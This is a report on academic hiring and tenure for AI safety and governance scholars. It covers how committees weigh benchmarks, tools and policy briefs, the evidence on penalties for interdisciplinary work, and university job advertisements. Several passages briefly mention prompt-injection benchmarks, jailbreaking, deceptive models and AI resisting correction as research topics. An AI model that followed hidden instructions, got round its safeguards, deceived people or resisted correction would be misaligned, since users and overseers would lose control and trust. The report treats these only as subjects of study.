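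A policy researcher can get credit for the original part by publishing it separately. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models, and was aimed at policymakers as much as at researchers. Its eight authors posted it as a preprint in October 2023. It later passed peer review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and NeurIPS (2026) selected it for presentation at this year's conference. A committee that would have counted a report on corporate transparency as service can count this as a journal article.

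The United Kingdom gives policy work more direct credit. Every several years, the government's research funders grade university departments in the Research Excellence Framework and use the results to distribute around £2 billion a year. In the 2021 exercise, 60% of a department's grade came from publications and other outputs, 25% from impact outside academia and 15% from its research environment. Departments showed impact with case studies of up to five pages, each of which traced a benefit or change, such as a new regulation, to research done at that university.

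One good case study could count about as much as ten papers. A department with 40 full-time researchers had to submit 100 outputs and four case studies, so each output determined 0.6% of its grade and each case study 6.25%. A British head of department therefore has a strong reason to keep a safety researcher whose work has changed a regulator's testing rules, even if that person publishes little.

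This system grades departments rather than individual researchers, and a department of 40 needs only a few case studies, so most policy work never appears in one. The research behind each case study also had to meet a minimum quality standard, which excluded testimony based only on general expertise. In 2021, the credit stayed with the university where the research took place, so a case study was more useful for promotion there than for getting a job elsewhere.

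### A worked example

The following candidate is invented. In six years at an American research university, she has published six papers at the main machine learning conferences. The best known, from her second year, appeared in the NeurIPS benchmark track. It introduced a test of whether AI agents follow malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and several companies now report their scores on the test. That paper has 900 citations, and her other five have 60, 35, 20, 12 and 8.

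She also maintains an open-source tool for testing agents, which has many users but no paper describing it. She wrote a policy brief too, and a regulator adopted a testing procedure from it. Her teaching and funding are good enough that they won't affect the decision.

| Output | Papers | Citations | Under the 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1 | 900 | Research, if it revealed something new about agents |
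| Other five papers | 5 | 135 | Research, judged by the importance of the ideas |
| Tool | 0 | 0 | Research if the design is new, while upkeep is service |
| Policy brief | 0 | 0 | Probably service, though the testing procedure could be research |

Her case is weak by paper count. She has published one paper a year, and a colleague who discounts the benchmark track would count only five in total. If the last person the department promoted in machine learning had 15 papers, she looks unproductive.

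Her total of 1,035 citations is high, but 87% of those citations are to one paper, and her h-index is only 6. A rival with 15 papers cited 20 times each would have an h-index of 15 but only 300 citations in total. A committee could rank either person first, depending on which measure it used.

The 2025 guidance favours her most, since its criteria are what she discovered and who used it. Her benchmark has changed how companies test their agents, and few assistant professors can show anything similar. But the tool's popularity adds little if it only packages methods that other people invented, and a committee may still treat the brief as service.

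Suppose she first submits a conventional dossier. Her CV lists six papers and puts the tool and brief on the last page under "service". The department sends letter writers her four most recent papers, which leaves out the benchmark because it is four years old. The letter writers describe solid work and modest output. A college committee member who has never heard of her field sees that she has six papers and finds no reason to make an exception.

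She could present the same record differently by opening her research statement with the problem of how to tell whether an AI agent is safe to release. She would then explain that the benchmark exposes a failure, the tool lets other people look for it, and the regulator's procedure puts the method into practice. She would add a few sentences on what was new in each and which parts she did herself. She would also ask the regulator for a letter identifying the passages it adopted, because a vague claim of "policy influence" would be unconvincing.

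The department could also send the benchmark paper, two others and the tool to the letter writers, and choose one writer from a government testing institute. This would follow the September guidance and the 2015 memo, which suggested judging tenure on three to five works. In the report, the chair could explain that the benchmark track is as selective as the main track, and include the guidance for readers outside computer science, as Swarthmore does with the association's article.

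How much this helps depends on the department. At American University, she could argue that the tool and perhaps the procedure are themselves scholarship. At Oregon, the tool would count only if many people cited it, so she should have published a paper about it two or three years earlier. At South Carolina, her six papers would have to meet the research requirement by themselves, and the new presentation would mainly help show how important one of them was.

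Even there, her benchmark could change the result. South Carolina requires yes votes from at least 60% of the tenured professors who take part, so she would need 12 out of 20. If the conventional dossier had persuaded ten of them, a letter explaining that companies test their agents with her benchmark might persuade the other two. The letter would be much less likely to change the outcome if most of the 20 thought that six papers were too few.

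## Are scholars of AI governance penalised for crossing disciplines?

Scholars of AI governance are probably penalised when a traditional discipline judges them by its own standards, but probably face little or no penalty when they move to a school that wants their mix of skills. Nobody seems to have studied their careers directly, so this is an inference. Studies of other academics have found that people who cross disciplines are less likely to win grants or to start out at a top university in their own field, but none of these studies counted tenure votes.

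### How a penalty could arise

AI governance draws on computer science, law, political science, economics and philosophy, fields with different standards for a good publication record. Someone who studies how regulators should test AI systems might publish one paper at FAccT, one in a law review and one in a political science journal. Each member of a committee may recognise only the venue from their own field and regard the other two papers as obscure.

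Letter writers have a similar difficulty, because a law professor has to take the experiments on trust and a machine learning professor has to do the same with the legal argument. Both may write cautiously, and a committee may mistake their caution for faint praise. Bammer makes a similar point about grants in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, arguing that reviewers from one discipline may be poorly equipped to judge how a proposal would combine several.

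Authorship customs vary more across AI governance than within computing, since law professors often write alone and machine learning papers usually have several authors. *Challenges facing interdisciplinary researchers* notes that a similar difference between life scientists and people who study science teaching often matters in promotion and tenure decisions.

A candidate with a joint appointment, a professorship shared by two departments, may need the approval of both, and a second veto cannot improve the candidate's chances. If each department would approve 90% of such candidates and the two decided independently, 81% would get both approvals. Real departments read the same dossier and often agree, so the loss would be smaller.

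Papers that combine fields may also take longer to write, because their authors have to learn unfamiliar methods and agree on what their terms mean. A year's delay matters much more to an assistant professor on six-year probation than to a colleague with tenure.

### Papers and grants

The extra time does seem to cost people some papers. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied 854 scientists at 52 American research centres that work with industry, and about 32,000 of their articles. They scored each article by how widely its references ranged across fields:

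$$\text{score} = 1-\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here *p* is the share of an article's references that belong to a field, and *s* is the similarity of two fields, from 0 to 1. An article that cited computer science and law equally would score 0.45 if their similarity were 0.1. One that cited computer science and statistics equally would score 0.1 if their similarity were 0.8.

Scientists at the 80th percentile of this score had published about 24 articles, compared with 26 for otherwise similar scientists at the 20th percentile. With the number of articles held constant, they had more citations, 297 against 253. When the researchers included the citations lost by publishing fewer articles, the overall effect of interdisciplinarity on citations was slightly negative. Citations also varied more among interdisciplinary papers.

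A difference of two articles is small and would rarely decide a tenure case. Scientists in highly interdisciplinary fields faced little or no penalty, perhaps because they had better training for such work and more examples to follow. That is encouraging for AI governance, where crossing disciplines is normal.

Leahey and colleagues think most of the delay in interdisciplinary work comes before peer review, while people plan and carry out the research. Among 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones spent no longer under review. Interdisciplinary work reduced output less for scientists who kept working with the same co-authors. Scientists who worked in several fields but kept each paper within one field published more than others.

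A governance scholar could save time by writing a technical paper for computer scientists and a separate legal paper for lawyers, but each department would then recognise only half of the scholar's record. Although a paper that needs both kinds of expertise may take longer to write, it shows more clearly why a department should hire someone who has both.

The evidence on grants is stronger because it includes the applications that failed. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 field codes and give a percentage to each one they chose. The researchers used these codes and percentages to measure how far apart a proposal's fields were and how evenly it was divided among them. Under their model,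 a proposal in a single field has a success rate of about 20.5%, compared with 14.7% for one with the widest possible spread.

Interdisciplinary grant proposals were still less successful after adjusting for the main research field, the type of institution and the number of investigators. Reviewers may have been biased, or the proposals may have been less focused, but the data can't distinguish these explanations. A governance scholar who depends on general grant competitions should probably expect more rejections than a colleague with a conventional project.

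### First jobs

*Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence on hiring. The researchers followed 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and became tenure-track professors at 355 American universities. They scored each person's doctoral publications with nearly the same formula as Leahey and colleagues used, and compared people from similarly ranked universities who had similar publication records and advisors.

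In four of five broad fields, people whose doctoral work was more interdisciplinary were less likely to start at a top university. In the social sciences, each 0.1 increase in the interdisciplinarity score lowered the odds of a job at a top-5% university by 10.5%. If a political scientist with a score of 0.3 had a 10% chance of such a job, a similar one with a score of 0.5 would have about an 8% chance.

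Mathematics and computing, which the study treats as one field, was the exception, with no clear penalty overall. A penalty did appear among people with doctorates from top universities and among those who stayed in the field of their doctorate. The result is less certain for computer science than for other subjects because the score depends on classifying cited journals, and computer scientists cite many conference papers.

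The penalty fell mainly on people who stayed in their original field. For those who moved to a different field, interdisciplinary doctoral work made little or no difference to their chances at a top university. In the social sciences, it slightly raised the chance of moving to a distant field at such a university. So a computer scientist who writes about regulation may be at a disadvantage when applying to computer science departments but not to a policy school.

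One likely reason is that departments prefer people whose work resembles their own. The professors already at top universities were less interdisciplinary than those elsewhere, and new hires with narrower doctoral work did research closer to their colleagues'. The sample includes only people who got a tenure-track job. If interdisciplinary researchers were less likely to get one, the real penalty would be larger.

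Zheng and colleagues also found that people whose doctoral work was more interdisciplinary published more over the ten years after their doctorates, especially in the life and social sciences. This is hard to reconcile with Leahey and colleagues' finding of lower output. However, the two studies measured interdisciplinarity at different career stages, and broad training may help people even if each paper that combines fields takes longer. A hiring committee should not assume that a candidate with broad training will publish less.

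### Promotion and leaving research

The study that comes closest to examining tenure decisions is from Italy, where academics need national accreditation before a university can appoint them as associate or full professors. *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative* (Fini, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) examined 55,497 applications from the 2012 round. Each of 174 disciplines had its own panel of five full professors, and an applicant needed four votes. The study measured an applicant's fit with a discipline by the share of their articles in journals where its senior members also published.

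Applicants who fitted poorly were less likely to be accredited, and the gap was widest among those with the best records. The estimated chance of accreditation was 31% for a good fit and 21% for a poor one among applicants with weak records, and 75% and 38% among those with strong records.

Fini and colleagues conclude that the panels marked these applicants down to protect their disciplines from outsiders who might be influential enough to change them. The gap was larger in small disciplines and in those with their own journals, as this explanation predicts. If the panels had instead doubted the applicants' ability, a strong record should have reassured them.

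Part of the gap may simply reflect people applying outside their own discipline. Candidates could apply in several disciplines, and 38,394 people submitted the 55,497 applications. An excellent physicist who also applied in statistics would look like a strong candidate who fit poorly, and the statisticians could reasonably object that the work was physics. The study's measure can't distinguish such people from those whose research combines the two fields. It also rates records by journal impact factors, so we can learn little from it about fields that publish at conferences.

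Some interdisciplinary researchers leave before anyone considers them for promotion. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people who earned biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing within about eight years, while it took more than 20 years for half of those in the middle of the range to stop. The most specialised quarter also stopped earlier than the middle group, so being moderately interdisciplinary seems to have been safest.

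Berkes and colleagues suggest that the timing may be connected to tenure review, which comes about eight years after a doctorate for someone who has first done a postdoc. But people also stop publishing when they take a job in industry. The publication records came from PubMed, a biomedical database, so a biologist who moved into computer science might seem to have stopped publishing. Such moves are probably more common among the most interdisciplinary people, which would exaggerate the effect.

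### Does this apply to AI governance?

These studies mostly describe people hired or judged before ChatGPT, when few universities were looking for specialists in AI policy. Demand for people who combine AI with another subject has since grown. For example, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues, 2025) recommends hiring and supporting researchers who work on both AI and the physical sciences. Universities that want a combination of skills have less reason to treat it as a lack of focus.

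But a university that wants interdisciplinary AI research may not seek out governance scholars, because it can hire a chemist who uses machine learning instead. That chemist can publish in chemistry journals and have a conventional chemistry career, while a governance scholar may have no equivalent discipline to return to.

Demand also helps candidates more at hiring than at tenure. A dean may create a post because AI policy is urgent, but six years later the department will probably judge the candidate by its usual standards for papers and letters. Iowa State's physics department hired David Meltzer to build a specialty, then had second thoughts about that specialty. The same could easily happen in AI governance.

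The Italian results suggest that the choice of discipline also matters. A law faculty might be stricter about fit than a school whose professors come from many fields, because law has its own journals and a strong professional identity. But American law schools have long hired people with doctorates in economics, history and philosophy, so they may be used to judging unusual records.

### What each kind of school counts

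A governance scholar can apply to several kinds of school, and the same record may look strong at one and weak at another. The customs below are common in the United States, though individual schools differ.

| Where the post is | What usually counts most | What may need explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science department | Papers at selective conferences | Law review articles and books |
| Information school | Journal articles and conference papers, often including FAccT and CHI | Law review articles |
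| Public policy school | Articles in economics, political science or policy journals, and sometimes books | Conference papers |
| Law school | Long law review articles, often by one author | Conference papers with many authors |
| Political science or sociology department | Journal articles, and in some specialties a book | Conference papers and law review articles |

Law review articles are particularly hard to get credit for outside law schools, because students edit most American law reviews and choose what to publish. An article in a famous law review can help a scholar build a career in a law school, but it may not meet the University of South Carolina's requirement that computer scientists publish in peer-reviewed venues. Law professors, in turn, may know that a FAccT paper passed peer review and still wonder how much one of its seven authors contributed, or why it is only 12 pages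 long.

Books are the riskiest choice for someone who hasn't decided where to apply. A book on the politics of AI regulation might take four years and satisfy a political science department, but a computer science department might treat that time as a gap in the publication record.

Information schools are probably the easiest fit for sociotechnical research. Many study how people and organisations use technology, and their professors often trained in different disciplines. Research on how hospital staff respond to an AI system's mistakes would be ordinary there. But a school with many computer scientists may judge people much as a computer science department does, so a candidate should find out what recently promoted professors had published.

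Differences between schools can frustrate people even within one university. Pennsylvania State University set up a committee in late 2024 to review its tenure process, and professors told the committee about narrow definitions of scholarship and inconsistent standards across units. According to Penn State's *Promotion and tenure committee completes review, offers three recommendations*, the committee wants the university to recognise interdisciplinary research and scholarship that engages with policy. The committee did not raise or lower existing standards, and a separate group will have to work out what the change means in practice.

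### Written agreements and tenure homes

The simplest remedy is to settle the rules before the candidate accepts the job. Lehigh University requires a written memorandum for every professor with formal responsibilities outside their home department, whether these take up more or less than 40% of their effort. Duke University's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning the General Provisions of the Joint Hire* is a template that the deans of both schools sign, along with the provost or a vice provost. It includes a page where they can amend and recommit to the terms after the first year.

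For someone joining both computer science and law, a useful agreement would name the department that will hold the tenure vote. It could also state that FAccT papers and law review articles both count as major publications, and that at least two letters will come from each field. It should limit total teaching and committee work, because the two departments' requests can each seem reasonable but add up to too much.

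An agreement is most valuable when the people who made it leave, because a department may have two or three chairs during one professor's probation, and a new chair may not know what an earlier one promised. The *Tenure Promotion Research Brief* (2021) from a2ru, an alliance of universities that promotes research in the arts, similarly advises universities to make their tenure policies on interdisciplinary work explicit. But an agreement can't make colleagues value a paper they consider weak, and nobody seems to have compared tenure results with and without one.

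When a professor has one tenure home, a single department decides on tenure, even if another unit pays part of the salary. The other unit has no veto, and it is clear whose standards apply. Penn State's Huck Institutes, which support research in the life sciences, share the cost of professors in this way. Their *Faculty Co-Hire Policy* lets them pay up to half of a professor's salary, but never more than the home department pays.

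The choice of tenure home matters more for scholars who cross disciplines. Someone with five FAccT papers and one law review article would be safer with tenure in an information school and a secondary title in law, while someone with the opposite record would be safer with tenure in law. A candidate who chooses the more prestigious department without considering this could spend six years on work that doesn't meet that department's tenure standard.

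A secondary appointment still takes time. Leahey and colleagues mention research on Stanford professors whose productivity fell when they took joint appointments. A junior scholar may get most of the benefit from an unpaid courtesy title, which usually gives access to the other department's students and seminars without a full share of its duties.

### Mixed committees and group hiring

A committee drawn from both fields can recognise more of the venues where a candidate publishes and choose better letter writers. The Italian study offers some indirect support, because poor fit with the discipline hurt strong applicants less when the panel's own publications were less typical of it. The universities ministry drew most panel members at random from the eligible professors, so it is less likely that anyone deliberately chose open-minded panels. But each discipline had only one panel, so the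 comparison is between disciplines that may have differed in other ways.

All the members of those panels also represented the same discipline, so the panels were not truly mixed. A mixed committee could be worse for a candidate if each side defended its own standards. It would probably work best with at least one member who has published in both fields and can explain how the parts of the candidate's record fit together.

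Some universities go further and hire several people around a shared subject. McIlwain (2026), in *ICDS announces 26 co-hires in support of AI initiatives*, reports that Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences recently appointed 26 professors, who join more than 30 earlier shared hires. Each of the 26 has a dual appointment in a home unit and the institute. Some belong to a group that links the Harrisburg campus with the medical college, the Dickinson law school and a centre for clinical research.

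An arrangement like this could help a governance scholar find co-authors, doctoral students and senior colleagues who understand the work. The benefit at tenure is less certain. If the 26 professors are spread across many departments, each may still be the only person working on AI and society in the department that votes on their case. The institute's director could write a supporting letter, but colleagues might discount it because the institute helped to hire the candidate.

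There is some evidence that joining a research centre does not by itself reduce the penalty for interdisciplinary research. Leahey and colleagues compared scientists' work in the five years before and after their centres opened and found no such reduction. Those centres brought together people who already had jobs, so hiring a group from the start might work better. Zheng and colleagues list group hiring and dual appointments among the remedies that researchers still need to study.

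Penn State's programme may also do more for applied AI than for governance. Its first cohort includes people who hope to influence policy, but the second hiring round focuses on AI and materials, AI and health, and the foundations of AI. Assistant professors from the first cohort will probably come up for tenure around 2031 or 2032. Comparing them with colleagues hired by the same departments in the same year would provide some of the first direct evidence on whether group hiring protects people who cross disciplines.

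## Which universities advertise professorships in AI safety?

Few universities advertise permanent posts with "AI safety" in the title. The clearest example is the University of York, which mainly wants someone who knows safety engineering. Other universities list safety or alignment among several areas they would consider, or use labels such as "trustworthy AI", "responsible AI" and "AI security". People who work on AI safety in the narrow sense could apply for many of these posts, but would usually compete with people who work on other topics.

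Individual advertisements can show what universities mean by each label, but not how common each label is, because there is no public list of these posts. Universities also seldom say which advertisement a new professor answered, so it is hard to tell who got most of these jobs.

### Safety in the title

For two years running, York's computer science department has advertised for a permanent Lecturer in AI Safety, roughly the British equivalent of an assistant professor. The University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026) asks for specialist knowledge of AI and for knowledge of safety analysis, which means working out how a system could cause harm and how to prevent it. The lecturer would join a group that has studied the safety of complex computer systems for nearly four decades and has long-standing links with Rolls-Royce and Jaguar Land Rover.

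Someone with a doctorate on deceptive language models would know the AI but might not know safety analysis. The two fields overlap in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. York's group works on safety cases, and some researchers now write them for advanced AI models. A candidate who had done so would be a strong one for the job.

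The previous year's post was more open to safety in the narrow sense. In the University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2025), the department invited applicants to present a vision for the safety of large language models, the combined safety and security of AI, or the safety of embodied AI such as robots. It still wanted publications that spanned AI and safety analysis. Ibrahim Habli, the contact for enquiries, has argued jointly with Fearnley that writers on AI have stretched the meaning of "safety", so the department unsurprisingly uses the word in its engineering sense.

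The University of York also advertised its 2026 post as *Lecturer in AI* (2026), with the same reference number and closing date, so a search for "safety" in job titles could have missed it.

### Safety as one area among several

UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* (2026) comes closer to the narrow sense of AI safety than the other American advertisements, although its title doesn't mention safety. The areas it lists include "the interpretability and controllability of AI systems", safety, security and methods of evaluation. These match several of the subfields that produce the most safety papers at the main conferences.

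However, Irvine also wants someone who can contribute to an application such as robotics, manufacturing or power grids. A researcher who tests AI agents could propose to study agents that operate a grid, but someone who studies only the internal workings of language models would find it harder to propose a relevant project. Irvine asks for up to three key publications, much as the Computing Research Association recommends, so a short publication list may hurt an applicant less there.

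The University of Washington's *Assistant Professor, Tenure-Track, AI* advertises a post at its information school starting in September 2027. The school is interested in AI "broadly defined" and lists "AI safety, governance, policy, and cybersecurity" as one example, which would suit a governance scholar as well as a technical one. But it also mentions language processing, machine learning and computational social science, so it could easily fill the post without hiring anyone in safety.

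Binghamton University, part of New York's state system, interprets safety differently. Its advertisement for a *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* lists five areas, including "AI Safety & Trustworthiness", which it explains as adversarial AI, platform integrity, bot detection and robust or secure systems. Research on how attackers get past a chatbot's safeguards would fit, but someone who studies whether a model hides its aims might have to rely on the statement that the areas are not exhaustive. Three of the other four areas mostly concern online communities, misinformation or social media, so the strongest applicants will probably be people who study online platforms.

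The University of Amsterdam advertised for an *Assistant Professor of Natural Language Processing* to work on large reasoning models, AI alignment, and AI for science and research. In language processing, "alignment" often includes work that aims only to make chatbots more useful. The post is at an institute for logic, language and computation, where philosophers and logicians work alongside computer scientists, so a candidate with a theoretical approach to alignment might find interested colleagues.

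Johns Hopkins University is unusual in having a track for AI policy within a computer science search. This suggests the department sees some policy work as research and not just service, though it doesn't explain in the advertisement how a tenure committee would judge that work. The search also supports university-wide clusters, including one on the governance and ethics of AI and one on the "Security and Safety of Autonomous Systems". The second could include research on AI agents, but "autonomous systems" more often refers to robots and vehicles.

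### Trustworthy, responsible and secure AI

Labels without the word "safety" can cover more narrow-sense research than labels that include it. The University of Würzburg's *University Professorship for Responsible AI* (2026), in Germany, lists adversarial robustness and mechanistic interpretability among its areas. The university requires outstanding achievements in only one listed area, so a specialist in either of these would qualify. But the list also includes energy-efficient AI and pruning neural networks, which makes them smaller so that they need less computing power. Würzburg could therefore appoint someone whose work has little to do with safety in either sense.

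The full title of Stony Brook University's *Assistant/Associate Professor* posting refers to "Trustworthy AI in the era of Large Language models", but the university welcomes candidates from all areas of AI and machine learning. Trustworthy AI is one of three areas of particular interest, alongside AI for programming and AI for science. None of the three is required, so an expert in computer vision could get the job.

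The University of Arizona's College of Information Science sought several assistant professors for autumn 2026. In its advertisement, *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence*, the college asks for expertise in AI-driven cybersecurity, or in the trustworthiness, explainability or fairness of AI. AI-driven cybersecurity normally means using AI to defend computer networks, not making AI itself secure. The second area is AI safety in the broad sense. An interpretability researcher could reasonably apply under explainability, but someone who works on dangerous capabilities would have to argue that this is part of trustworthiness.

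The fuller version of the same notice, the University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence (Tenure Track)*, lists these specialties as preferred qualifications. The minimum qualifications are a doctorate in a relevant field and recent AI papers in respected venues, so an applicant from another area of AI safety could still meet them.

The University of Georgia advertised two tenure-track posts in computer science, one emphasizing AI security and the other the security of computer systems. The university didn't define AI security in its short notice. Research on model theft or on malicious instructions hidden in web pages would almost certainly count, and both topics belong to safety in the narrow sense. A security group may be less interested in research on models that misbehave without an attacker.

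British universities have used similar labels for permanent posts. The University of Bath's *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is open to people from every area of AI and lists AI security among its preferences. The University of Surrey's *Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions trustworthy machine learning among other areas. The University of Manchester's *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer in AI Trust and Security (Criminology)* (2026) is part of a £4.73 million investment, and the university was particularly interested in people who combine AI with criminology.

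The University of Colorado Boulder advertised a post in "Trustworthy and Scalable AI Systems" and connected safety with automated reasoning and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check what a program can do. Computer scientists who specialise in proving that programs are correct may understand "trustworthy" differently again from other researchers. A candidate who tests language models by experiment might seem like an outsider there.

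The table gives the terms of the main posts and the narrow-sense research that would fit each best.

| University | Department or school | Rank and terms | Best fit within narrow-sense safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of York | Computer science | Lecturer, permanent | Safety cases for AI models |
| UC Irvine | Electrical engineering and computer science | Assistant professor, tenure-track | Interpretability, control, evaluations |
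| University of Washington | Information school | Assistant professor, tenure-track | Governance, evaluations |
| Binghamton University | School of Computing | Assistant or associate professor, tenure-track | Adversarial robustness, misuse |
| University of Amsterdam | Institute for Logic, Language and Computation | Assistant professor, 18 months, then permanent after a good assessment | Alignment training |
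| Johns Hopkins University | Computer science | All ranks, tenure-track | Governance, safety of AI agents |
| University of Würzburg | Mathematics and computer science | Full professor for life, or six years with a tenure track | Interpretability, adversarial robustness |
| Stony Brook University | Computer science | Assistant or associate professor, tenure-track or tenured | Any technical work |
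| University of Arizona | College of Information Science | Assistant professor, tenure-track | Interpretability |
| University of Georgia | Computer science | Assistant professor, tenure-track | Attacks on AI systems and defences |

Conceptual research on AI risk doesn't fit most of these posts well, but it may fit posts in philosophy. The University of Michigan's *Tenure-track Faculty Position in Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) was open to assistant professors and to people who would start with tenure. In Germany, Universität des Saarlandes' *Professorship "Ethics of AI"* asks for a firm background in philosophy and detailed knowledge of AI. A philosopher who writes about whether advanced AI would resist correction could apply for either post, but a computer scientist who proves theorems about idealised agents might lack the philosophical training.

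### Are safety posts more often temporary?

Jobs with "AI safety" in the title seem to be temporary more often than professorships with broader titles, mainly because many of them are research jobs. Besides York's two lectureships, the three clear examples of such jobs, one at Berkeley and two at Oxford, are all temporary.

UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) advertises a post at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded. The person hired would lead projects, set research directions, write papers and mentor doctoral students, much as a professor does. But the post lasts one year, and any extension depends on performance and funding.

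The Oxford jobs are in a machine learning group led by Yarin Gal. *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) is for someone who has a master's degree or is close to finishing one, and runs until October 2027. Its topics include safety alignment and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). *Senior Research Associate in Foundational AI Safety* (2024) was a one-year postdoctoral job with a possible extension.

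Research jobs usually depend on funding for a specific project, so their titles can be specific too. A permanent professor may stay for 30 years and has to teach students with many interests, so a department has good reason to choose a title that will still make sense when the research changes.

Two posts that mention alignment differ in job security because they are different kinds of job. The University of Pennsylvania's *Postdoctoral Researcher in the Mathematical Foundations of AI* would focus on the alignment of AI models, supervised by three professors, as a step towards a later job. Amsterdam's post is an assistant professorship that becomes permanent after a positive assessment.

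A research job can pay as much as a professorship. Berkeley offers a scientist $124,200 to $156,000 a year, while the information school at Washington offers a professor $13,000 to $14,935 a month for nine months, or about $117,000 to $134,000. But if the Berkeley scientist works all year, the maximum salary is $13,000 a month, which is Washington's minimum, and the Washington professor may be able to earn more from grants over the summer.

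Some temporary posts are meant to lead to permanent ones. The University of Alabama School of Law (2026) created an AI Risk Governance Fellowship to prepare a junior scholar for the tenure-track market in law. York's 2025 post starts with three years as a research fellow, supported by a gift from the Joan & Irwin Jacobs Foundation, and becomes a lectureship in 2028. This is much safer for a researcher than a three-year fellowship with nothing promised afterwards.

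### Endowed chairs

Universities have recently created several endowed chairs in AI, which are professorships funded by the income from an invested gift. Most have general titles. For example, the University of Oxford (2024) appointed Michael Wooldridge to its permanent Ashall Professorship of Artificial Intelligence. Oxford was then hiring its safety researchers on one-year contracts.

The University of Toronto's advertisement for a chair named after Geoffrey Hinton, *Associate Professor/Professor* (2026), gives the area as AI and doesn't mention safety, although Hinton has warned that AI could threaten humanity. A safety researcher could still win the chair on their record. According to U of T Magazine's *A New Chair for the Next Stage of AI*, Google contributed $10 million and the university matched it, with the aim of turning research into advances in health, sustainability and public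 life. The chair lasts for five years and is renewable, while the professorship that comes with it is in the tenure stream.

Harvey Mudd College's *Segal Endowed Professorship in AI* (2026) lists AI foundations, theory, language models and software engineering as subject areas, but not safety. Georgetown's new chair comes closer to safety, as the university expects it to speed up work on technology and ethics, according to its student newspaper, The Hoya. The paper reports that a $13.7 million gift will fund a computer scientist who works on AI.

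The University of Waterloo in Canada made Amir-Hossein Karimi its O'Donovan Chair in Trustworthy AI, according to its article *New O’Donovan Chair to lead AI research in trust and safety* (2025). Karimi's laboratory develops AI for safe, reliable and human-aligned decisions. But Karimi was already an assistant professor there, so the chair did not create a new job. It provides $100,000 a year for research over five years, which could help a junior professor build a stronger case for tenure.

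The name of a chair often doesn't show what its holder studies. New India Abroad reports that the University of New Mexico appointed Pavithra Prabhakar, an expert on trustworthy AI and machine learning for safety-critical systems, to a chair in mathematical and engineering software. The University of Virginia gave David Danks, who works on the ethics of AI, a chair that covers philosophy, AI and data science, according to the Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Foundation-funded professorship brings leading AI ethics and philosophy scholar to UVA* (2025).

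None of these chairs has "AI safety" in its name. A donor would need several million dollars to endow one that did. Universities commonly spend about 4% of an endowment each year, so the New Mexico chair's $2 million would provide about $80,000 a year, less than most professors' salaries. A gift of $5 million would provide about $200,000. The donor would also have to persuade the university to accept a specific title that it might have to keep for a century.

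### What the large hiring drives ask for

American universities are hiring far more people to use AI than to make it safe. Harvard is the clearest example. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) describes at least five searches for people who will apply AI in fields such as statistics, the life sciences and quantum science. The two statistics posts mention "trustworthy AI-enabled discovery", but this concerns whether scientists can rely on results they obtain with AI, and would not obviously cover research on models that deceive their users.

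Harvard's engineering school is running a separate search for a computer scientist who connects AI with other areas of the field. Someone who works on both AI and security could apply for that post, even though safety isn't part of the description.

*Rice University Launches Universitywide AI Initiative With 75 Faculty Hires* (2026) mentions the university's ambition to lead in "responsible AI". The 75 posts are spread across disciplines, and the announcement doesn't reserve any for safety. The University of Utah's *One-U RAI Cluster Hires Program* uses the same phrase for a programme whose themes include AI for the environment. The university is particularly interested in candidates who combine social and technical research, which may help governance scholars more than researchers who study models' internal workings.

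Ohio State University plans to hire 100 tenure-track professors over five years in three groups: foundational AI, applied AI, and responsible AI and cybersecurity (*Ohio State to hire 100 new faculty with AI expertise*, 2025). The last group would have about 33 people if all three were the same size, but Ohio State has not promised that, and many of the 33 might work on protecting ordinary computer networks.

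Washington University in St. Louis offers a better opening for people who study AI agents. It plans to recruit more than 30 professors over three years, and its *AI Faculty Cluster Hire* describes one of the four themes as the technical modelling of systems with many agents and the institutions needed to oversee them. This would suit research on multi-agent safety as well as governance. In the arts and sciences, however, a department has to propose each search for review by the dean's advisers and the provost's office, so a safety researcher's chances there depend on a department wanting to hire one.

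Other hiring drives have little to do with safety. The Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) expects to fill more than 40 posts in subjects from engineering to business and design. The University of Chicago's *$50 million gift to advance UChicago research and support faculty in AI* describes a plan to raise nearly $200 million to recruit, retain and support 20 scholars who use computational thinking in their own disciplines, or about $10 million per scholar. Together, Rice, Ohio State, WashU and RIT plan at least 245 posts. Even if one in 20 went to someone who works on safety in the narrow sense, that would be about 12 people.

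### Designated posts or open searches?

A designated post may be easier to get approved, as Harvard's experience shows. The university had paused hiring in 2025, and David Johnston, the dean of science, told department chairs that their request needed a coherent intellectual theme and a connection with undergraduate teaching. He chose AI partly because university leaders were already enthusiastic about it, and got approval for 5.5 searches. A dean elsewhere could make a similar case for AI safety, but it would probably succeed only where the leadership already cared about the subject.

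Safety researchers who apply for a designated post also avoid competing with applicants from all of computer science. The University of Toronto's *Assistant Professor, Computer Science* (2025) advertised three posts without naming any area. If such a search attracted 300 applicants, and the 20 who worked on safety were as good as the others on average, the chance that the best applicant worked on safety would be one in 15. In a search limited to safety, one of those 20 would come first.

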